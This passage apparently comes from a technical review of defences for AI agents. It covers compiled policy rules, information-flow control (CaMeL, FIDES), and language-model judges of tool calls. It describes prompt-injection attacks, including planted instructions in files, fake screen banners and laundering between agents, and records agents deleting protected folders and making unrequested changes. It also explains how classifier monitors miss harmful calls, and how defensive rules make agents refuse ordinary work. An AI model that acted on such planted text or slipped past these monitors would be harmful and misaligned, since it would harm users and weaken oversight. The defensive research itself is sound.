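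### "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles policies into data instead of code. People first write a fixed vocabulary of conditions, 34 of them for the airline, retail and telecom policies. A language model then matches each sentence of the policy with a condition and the tools it should guard. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules are kept. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

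Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. The check repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. It found such structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail. After repairs, rejections and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

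The basic economy rule passed every check, but it is wrong. Another sentence in the policy lets basic economy customers change cabin if they keep the same flights, and the agent makes that change with the tool that the rule restricts. Yu and colleagues examined the calls that their rules would have refused in successful airline runs. The basic economy rule would have refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. The researchers identify four of these as false refusals. In the other 11, a language model judge flagged something the rule doesn't cover, such as the payment method.

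A person had made the same mistake in one of the 16 hand-written airline rules that the researchers used to measure compliance independently. That rule also blocks every use of that tool on a basic economy booking. In runs without enforcement, the compiled rules would have refused 228 calls, all of which also violated the hand-written rules. Comparing two sets of rules can reveal something that one of them omits, but not a misreading they share.

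Compilation can also reverse a rule's meaning. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks, but replaying it on recorded conversations exposed the error, because it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This replay test flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in such runs. It missed the mistaken cabin refusals because all the airline rules together refused only 72% of calls to `update_reservation_flights`.

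With the compiled rules, the share of executed changes that broke the hand-written rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 compared with 353. Its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but chance could explain either difference. The compiler had produced no rule for two clauses that accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail breaches. It had found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 retail sections. If the compiled and hand-written rules both omit a clause, breaches of it are not blocked and do not appear in the measured breach rate.

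The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before any action that updates the database. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the figure falls to 36.8%. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the stricter reading, but the airline would have to say which reading it intended. They have published the compiled rules but not the compiler, so others can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

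### Permissions fitted to the request

A company policy covers every task, so it usually permits more than any one task needs. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules for all tasks with permissions for the task at hand. Before the agent starts, ActGov uses the user's request to limit the tools and resources available. An assistant asked to summarise job applications and email Julie might get permission to read the hiring folder and send email, but not to delete files. One fixed rule forbids sending data out when the action derives from planted text. Other rules impose conditions in doubtful cases, such as when the origin of a tool call's argument is uncertain.

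ActGov reduces each call and its context to a record with a fixed set of fields and possible values. Code fills in some fields, such as whether the task permits the tool, and a language model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. ActGov then applies its rules to the completed record to decide on the call.

A language model drafts the rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of failures. A solver checks each draft by looking for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

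Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here Domain(r) means that r is a possible record, P(r, v) means that the rules give decision v for r, and A(r, v) means that this decision meets a stated safety condition. Any solution is a case where the rules break the safety condition, so the model revises the rules. If no solution exists, the rules meet the condition for every possible record. However, the solver can't check whether the model will fill in a record correctly during a task, or whether the researchers thought of every safety condition.

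On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models, whereas 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. Benign success with DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose legitimate tasks include instructions from third parties, attack success with the same model fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and benign success from 76.7% to 60.0%. Progent's benign success was 21.7%, but the comparison favours ActGov because GPT-5.5 and human reviewers had refined its rules over ten rounds, using other attack cases from the same benchmark.

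The rules did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules refined on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but benign success fell to 10.0%. When they applied the rules refined on AgentDyn to AgentDojo, benign success was 22.4%. An agent with such rules will therefore probably refuse a lot of ordinary work when an operator gives it new tools, until someone revises the rules.

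Deriving permissions from the request can also fail when the request lacks a necessary detail. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file but doesn't give the account number. A policy based on this request can't specify the recipient in advance, so a payment to an account planted by an attacker can pass. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks, it reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 remaining successful attacks came from this task and another that asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month".

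NOMOS had a standing rule that payment recipients must be named by the user or appear in the transaction history. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the legitimate bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. Yu and colleagues had to write this policy themselves because AgentDojo doesn't provide one. Benign success was 79.2% without a defence, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent, though with only 16 tasks the difference between the two defences could be due to chance.

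### Facts the agent never sees

Some breaches depend on facts that appear in neither the request nor the material the agent reads. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". Human resources left the sheet there temporarily, and only HR staff and managers may see it. The file list doesn't show this restriction, so the agent shares all three files.

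Wu and Gong call an action a policy-invisible violation when it breaks a company rule, but the user has asked for it, it makes sense in the conversation, and no tool result contains the relevant policy information. No attacker is involved. The user may not know about the rule either, so asking for confirmation might not help.

To measure the problem, they built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark with 60 such cases and 60 permitted ones. The tools return ordinary business data without labels such as "confidential". Separate records, which the agent can't see, describe 40 documents and 30 contacts, including three people called John Chen with different roles. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted every case, and people reviewed all 600 runs. The agents broke the policy in 286 of the 300 runs on risky cases. Their prompt told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably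 raised this number.

Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, still without saying which files or people they applied to. Breaches fell to 122 of 300, ranging from 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. So a model's judgement does matter, but it can't make up for missing information. An agent that knows some personnel files are restricted may hesitate over a "Team Reference Sheet", but it can't distinguish a restricted sheet from a harmless one with the same name. If it refuses both, it avoids the breach but fails a legitimate request. In the permitted cases, the researchers counted breaches but not needless refusals.

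Their alternative, Sentinel, checks calls from outside the model and can read the hidden records. It represents people and documents as a graph, adds the effects of the proposed call to a temporary copy, and tests the result against seven rules. In the onboarding case, the call would send the restricted sheet to David Liu, who has no human resources role, so Sentinel blocks the call.

Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to the completed runs and found that it would have blocked 267 of the 304 breaches that reviewers had identified, with five false alarms. A simpler check that searched visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money caught 122. Wu and Gong also designed the cases, the records and Sentinel's rules, so the result shows that a check with complete records can detect many of these breaches, but not how well it would work with a real company's records.

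The researchers also tested Sentinel with missing records. With complete records, it caught every violation in this test. It caught 86.8% on average after they removed a random 10% of the people and documents, and 51.6% after they removed half. Removing the labels that separate internal from external people and documents reduced detection to 40.0%. Better rules can't detect a breach that depends on a missing fact, so Sentinel can catch at most the share of breaches for which the records contain every necessary fact.

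Better model judgement alone can't overcome this limit, because two cases that require different decisions may look identical to the agent. Giving the agent the missing facts might help, but Wu and Gong withheld them throughout their experiments. A separate check with access to the facts can stop the call even if the agent ignores them.

### Permitted deletions that nobody wanted

A policy engine can have a clear rule and all the facts the rule mentions, and still allow an action nobody wanted. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied agents that can delete files and may find conflicting instructions in their stored memory. The October 2026 version tests a monitor outside the model. The monitor checks a cryptographic tag, which only holders of a secret key can produce, before a memory record enters the prompt. It also compares a file's location with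 a token before the file is deleted. The token grants permission for a limited part of the file system and is never shown to the model.

Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox with real files. In 750 of them, the monitor received a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record, and it rejected every one before calling the model. Agents tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's scope, but no file outside the scope was deleted in any trial. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a link inside the permitted area that led outside it. A check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed those deletions.

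The monitor did not prevent unwanted deletions inside the permitted area. In 42 trials, the software running the agent already held a valid token when an instruction to delete files arrived through a trusted channel. The agent deleted files within the token's scope in 31 of those trials. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who lacks it. For example, a component that stores incoming documents may sign all of them, including an attacker's text. The signature shows which component stored the text, but not whether the text's author had the right to order a deletion. Similarly, an email to an approved address can contain unapproved content.

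A token that listed particular files instead of a folder would prevent some of these deletions. But someone would have to know which files the task requires, and the user may not name them in the request.

Leong calls the sandbox trials a functional-correctness test. The checks are deterministic, so the trials show that the checks worked as designed on the tested cases, not how well they would resist an attacker who adapts. Leong didn't test stolen tokens, stolen keys or simultaneous requests.

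In the first version of the study, Leong treated a keyword score as evidence that models recognised forged claims of authority, but the keywords had mostly matched negated phrases. Leong has withdrawn that interpretation, along with statements about notifying vendors and releasing the code and data. The new version comes without code or data, so outsiders can't check the sandbox results.

In another experiment, Leong measured how often 29 models, as labelled by the service that supplied them, tried to delete a protected folder. The original scoring rule counted a delete call only if its path contained the protected folder's path, which gave an average of 1.21%. This rule missed calls to delete a parent folder, which would also remove the protected folder. Including those calls raised the average to 12.9%, and counting every delete call raised it to 20.2%. Leong chose the broader path rule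 after seeing the data, so the 12.9% figure is less reliable. But a policy engine that used the original rule to protect the folder would have let an agent delete it by deleting its parent.

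## Restricting actions by where the data came from

The tokens in Leong's sandbox limited which files an agent could delete, but a valid token worked no matter who had written the text that led to the deletion. Information-flow control takes the origin of that text into account. It labels data with where it came from and who may see it, carries those labels along as the agent copies, summarises and combines the data, and checks them when the agent calls a tool. The technique dates from the 1970s, but applying it to an agent means redesigning the agent, because a language model mixes everything in its prompt.

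### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, which they write as T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, the result keeps only the readers that both pieces share. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the label

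{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

and only Ben and Carla may read it.

Two rules use the labels when the agent calls a tool. The trust rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call and all the call's arguments are trusted. The readers rule allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who will receive it is permitted to read it. The readers rule doesn't prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still trick the agent into emailing a confidential file to Ben, who is permitted to read it, but the rule would block an email of the same file to an outsider.

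Labels are hard to keep precise when data passes through a language model, because any part of the prompt can influence any part of the response. The safe assumption is that the response carries the combined label of the whole prompt. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, every call it proposes therefore counts as untrusted, and the trust rule blocks the consequential ones. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, with no attack present, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

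In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this split suits information-flow control because it keeps untrusted data out of the planner's prompt, so the planner's decisions can stay trusted.

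### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the split with labels. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

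Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner sees this request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
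name    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
doc     = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. At each `extract`, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an address. The interpreter stores that value in a variable, which the planner doesn't see. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, each value has a label that records its sources and permitted readers. Here the label on `address` lists the notes as a source, and the label on `doc` lists the people its owner shared it with as permitted readers. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

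Now suppose someone with access to the notes replaces Bob's address with an outsider's and adds an instruction to forward the whole folder. The instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote the program without reading the notes and the quarantined model can't call tools. The false address does reach `send_email`, but the policy denies the call if it requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment.

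If the attacker substituted the address of a colleague who may read the document, the readers rule would allow the email. A rule that recipient addresses must come from a trusted source would block it, but it would also block the email the user wanted, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the two protections in this example separately. A control-flow plan is a program fixed in advance that determines which tools run, and in what order, based on the values earlier tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among branches already in the plan but can't add new ones. An agent is CaMeL-secure under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and enforces S on every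 tool call. With an empty policy, CaMeL security is the same as control-flow integrity, and the email to the outsider in the example would be sent.

Neither property ensures that the answer is correct. Planted text can make the quarantined model return an empty summary or a false price, which the program will then use. The guarantee also assumes that the request and tool descriptions are trustworthy, the data is labeled correctly, the policy matches what people want, and the interpreter tracks labels without gaps.

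Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL can leak secret data. Its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. If a program changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low, the variable stays labeled public when the balance is high, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. CaMeL then lets the program send the variable out. Ordinary code outside the interpreter can also leak data when it retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit.

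To close such gaps, they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents whose interpreter tracks labels through every operation. They proved, with the proof checked in Lean, that secret inputs can change what an outside observer sees only to the extent that programs fail to finish. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees in two cases that differ only in secrets. Then

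Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ (div μ + div ν)

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions and div is the probability that the program doesn't finish. If both programs always finish, the observer learns nothing about the secrets. The theorem still relies on correct labels at the sources and suitable checks at the tools.

### How FIDES differs

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program first. After each tool call, code compares the labels on the result with the label on the planner's prompt. It adds trusted parts of the result to the prompt as text and stores untrusted parts in memory, so the prompt shows only the names of the variables that hold them. When FIDES reads an inbox, for example, the planner might see who sent each email and when, but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. The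 planner can use these names as arguments in later calls, and the harness fills in the contents just before each call runs.

A FIDES planner can thus adapt to the trusted parts of a result, which a CaMeL planner never sees. It can also read a variable's contents or send the variable to a quarantined model. Reading an untrusted variable makes the prompt untrusted, so the trust rule blocks consequential calls from then on.

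FIDES has another option for when the planner needs only a little information from untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and must answer yes or no. The planner reads that answer, and if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The yes or no is still untrusted, but a policy can accept it because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could still decide whether a meeting appears in the calendar and who is invited.

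FIDES prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public output, but someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would practically rule out any public action after the agent had read a secret.

The researchers ran FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both with GPT-4o, with the policy checks on and off. The table shows task success without attacks, averaged over AgentDojo's four areas with equal weight. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

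| Agent | Policy checks | Task success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | off | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | on | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | on | 50.0% | 0 |

The zeros partly reflect how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked trusted. An operator wouldn't know the attacks in advance.

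This kind of defence changes which actions the agent proposes, as well as blocking some of them. In the rows with the checks off, no policy blocked a call, yet FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent and let through about one-seventh as many attacks. The same model proposed different actions because it saw variable names instead of text and had to learn how to use them. Some failures occurred because the model confused one variable with another.

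Hiding text can also change a decision without causing a failure. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner saw the amounts and dates, but the subject lines were hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject line. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy forbade it, but the agent made a security decision with less information than an ordinary agent would have.

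### The cost of the split and the cost of the policies

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report in the later version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL. These figures alone don't show whether the ten-point rise came from the design, the model or the test setup, but a change of model could easily be enough. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

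Other researchers have reported much lower figures from reruns. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted the released CaMeL code to its own test setup. CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. Progent, which checks calls against permissions for the task, completed 59 tasks and let 24 attacks succeed. The adaptation may have disadvantaged CaMeL, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of CaMeL's policies from the effect of splitting the models.

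Garby and colleagues separated the effects of CaMeL's split and its policies by running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies off and then on. The split remains when the policies are off, because a planner still writes the program before any model processes untrusted text. Turning the policies on reduced task success from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. The size of the drop is uncertain, although it appeared with both models. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 points either side of these success rates.

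Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 finished runs with the policies off and in none of the 588 with them on, so the policies had few attacks left to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a call that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task, such as a payment when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions, so the split alone should stop those attacks. In the other 47, the program for the user's task might be enough for the attack to succeed.

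On this benchmark, the split provided nearly all of the measured protection, and the policies greatly reduced task success. An organisation might still need the policies, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to make the agent do something extra, whereas a confidentiality policy also covers a program that no attacker has influenced but that sends the wrong file to the wrong person. Garby and colleagues didn't run an undefended agent, so their figures don't show how much the split itself reduces task success. The best estimate is the 23.7-point loss that Costa and colleagues measured for FIDES with GPT-4o, which may be too high for newer models.

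The loss from policies also occurs outside CaMeL and banking. Garby and colleagues cite results from TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through the type system of the Haskell programming language. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

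### When the next step is in the data

Costa and colleagues define the tasks that suit a plan made in advance. A task t is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data turns out to be. Write ⟦t⟧(d) for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data is d, leaving out queries to the model. The condition is

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

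Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague meets this condition, because the agent can pass on the text without knowing what it contains. Summarising them first also meets it if a quarantined model writes the summary. Doing the tasks on a to-do list doesn't, because one list may include a payment and another a calendar entry.

The researchers classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on the data in this way, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. A planner can write branches for predictable cases, but it can't add a step when the data unexpectedly requires one. FIDES can open the variable and read the list, but the trust rule then blocks the payment.

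One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL's planner bypassed its own restriction by writing a loop that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool the instruction required. The program was fixed in advance, so the agent formally kept its control-flow integrity. But the program had a branch for every tool, so an attacker who could write to the file could choose any action. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

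Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, handles such tasks by endorsement, which means explicitly relabeling untrusted data as trusted. The planner writes the endorsements into its program before it sees any outside data. Using Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75.0% of the banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 64.6% and 54.2%, respectively. With endorsement available, 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The forged bill and the real one come from the same source with the same label, so information-flow control can only allow both or block both.

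AgentDojo has relatively few tasks of this kind, so it favours designs that plan first. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark with more of them and compares five defences on it. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed around half the tasks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Most of the defences completed more than 50% of tasks on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

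### Agents that work through a screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Planning in advance seems hardest for these agents, since each click depends on what the screen shows. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes a program with branches for the screens it predicts. At each step, a quarantined model that can process images describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

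These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the system solved 18.3% in three attempts per task when the planner's instructions had no guidance on observing and checking the screen. Adding that guidance raised the success rate to 58.3%.

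Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude had solved without the defence, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Users normally get one attempt, and the agent solved 28.4% of the tasks in a single attempt.

UI-TARS, a smaller open model with 7 billion parameters, reportedly improved from 24.4% on the full benchmark without the defence to 29.0% with it, but the second figure allows three attempts per task. With one attempt, the defended score works out at 22.0%, so the defence seems to have done little harm to UI-TARS's performance, but there is no sign that it helped.

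The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner again at every step with the full history. Of the 60 tasks, the CaMeL version solved 41.7% in one attempt and 65.0% in five. The FIDES version solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in five.

Foerster and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, which would be hard to write for screen-based agents. A call to `send_email` has a recipient that a rule can check, but a click at certain coordinates might close a window or confirm a purchase. This allows what the researchers call branch steering, in which false information on the screen sends the program down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. A fake cookie banner in an advertisement, for example, can get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. The researchers tried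 comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. Their attacks got past both checks in some form, and making the checks stricter interfered with ordinary tasks.

### Agents that call other agents

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment with job applicants, described earlier, a planted instruction led a group of three agents to email an outsider. All three ran CaMeL without data policies. The first agent fetched the applicant records, and the coordinating agent kept them away from its planner, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator included the applicant summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote an extra email into its program.

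Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of calls, such as fetching something and passing it on.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions that the receiving planner reads and one for variables that are hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels attached to variables passed between agents.

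The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the benefit came from two older models. For GPT-4.1, attack success fell from 36.1% without CaMeL to 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. None of these fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

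They measured the effect on task success using 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Better planners therefore seem to lose less, although the trend across models wasn't perfectly regular.

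Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data, and only later did it become clear that another step was needed. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period instead. The calling program continued with the wrong data because its planner hadn't written a check for that. The developers also had to add each tool's exact output format to its description, since the planner has to write code to handle results it will never see.

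## Language models as judges of tool calls

Labels and written rules rely on facts that software can record, such as who may read a file or how much a shop has already refunded, but some decisions depend on what somebody meant. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a software project). The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and proposes a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would block this command, but it would also block deletions that a programmer had explicitly requested.

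This case comes from an internal log of agents' mistakes that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Rules and labels also can't settle questions that depend on judging free text, such as whether a paragraph about someone's performance suits the colleague who will read it. A guard model can at least attempt such questions, because it can interpret the request, the message and a rule written in ordinary English.

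### Google's two checks

Google offers a judge of this kind, in preview, to companies that run agents on its cloud. A language model makes the decision, although Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* calls the judge a policy engine. Administrators write rules in plain English, and the judge applies them without translating them into a policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends the judge the call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules.

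A call must pass two checks. The first compares it with the company's rules. If a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, the judge should deny a refund of $89. The second compares the call with the user's request. If the user asked for a calendar summary and the agent proposes sending an email, the judge should deny the call even if no company rule mentions email. Administrators can switch off the second check.

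An ordinary condition on a tool call's arguments can enforce a refund limit exactly. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes a rule that needs more interpretation. A finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, so the judge has to recognise such results in the text of an email. The judge allows a message to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In another example, hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

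A Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. She recommends first testing the judge without enforcing its verdicts. She also advises putting any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's standing instructions. The judge has access only to the conversation, the instructions and the rules, so it can miss the policy-invisible violations that Wu and Gong describe.

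### What the judge reads

More context helps a judge understand a call, but it also gives an attacker, or the agent itself, more ways to influence the verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have handled this tradeoff differently.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that the user had agreed to something. It also removed the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a file told the agent to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier wouldn't read the file, but it could still detect that the user hadn't asked for this.

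In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the design Anthropic chose, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

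According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent, gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the action awaiting approval, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to find missing information, though it rarely does. The reviewer can check where a detail such as a job's name came from, but text planted in a tool's output can reach it.

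Anthropic has since restored some of the classifier's context. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives information about whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts about the environment give the classifier something to check without exposing it to the agent's own account of events.

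### Verdicts and missing verdicts

Google's judge returns ALLOW or DENY with a written reason. If it denies a call, the gateway replaces the agent's proposed action with a denial message. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows the judge using 1,859 tokens to approve one refund, nearly all of them input.

Claude Code uses a two-stage classifier to limit the computation spent on judging tool calls. Its harness first allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier. For the remaining calls, the classifier decides whether to block in a single token, with an instruction to block if in doubt. The same model then reconsiders only the calls it chose to block, reasoning step by step before it decides.

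The harness also needs a rule for when a judge fails to answer. Google Cloud's sample configuration sets an option called `failOpen` to false, which in normal usage means that a call doesn't go through if the gateway can't reach the judge. But some calls may never reach the judge. The judge doesn't support streamed responses, in which the agent's model delivers its output piece by piece, and it gives no verdict on requests whose web address doesn't match a pattern that the administrator set. Codex doesn't count a timeout as a denial, and it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

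### Published error rates

A judge can miss a harmful call or flag a harmless one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error, for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Calls tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
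| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can also let harmful calls through. The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes harm that nobody noticed, because an employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

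In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version did more good than harm.

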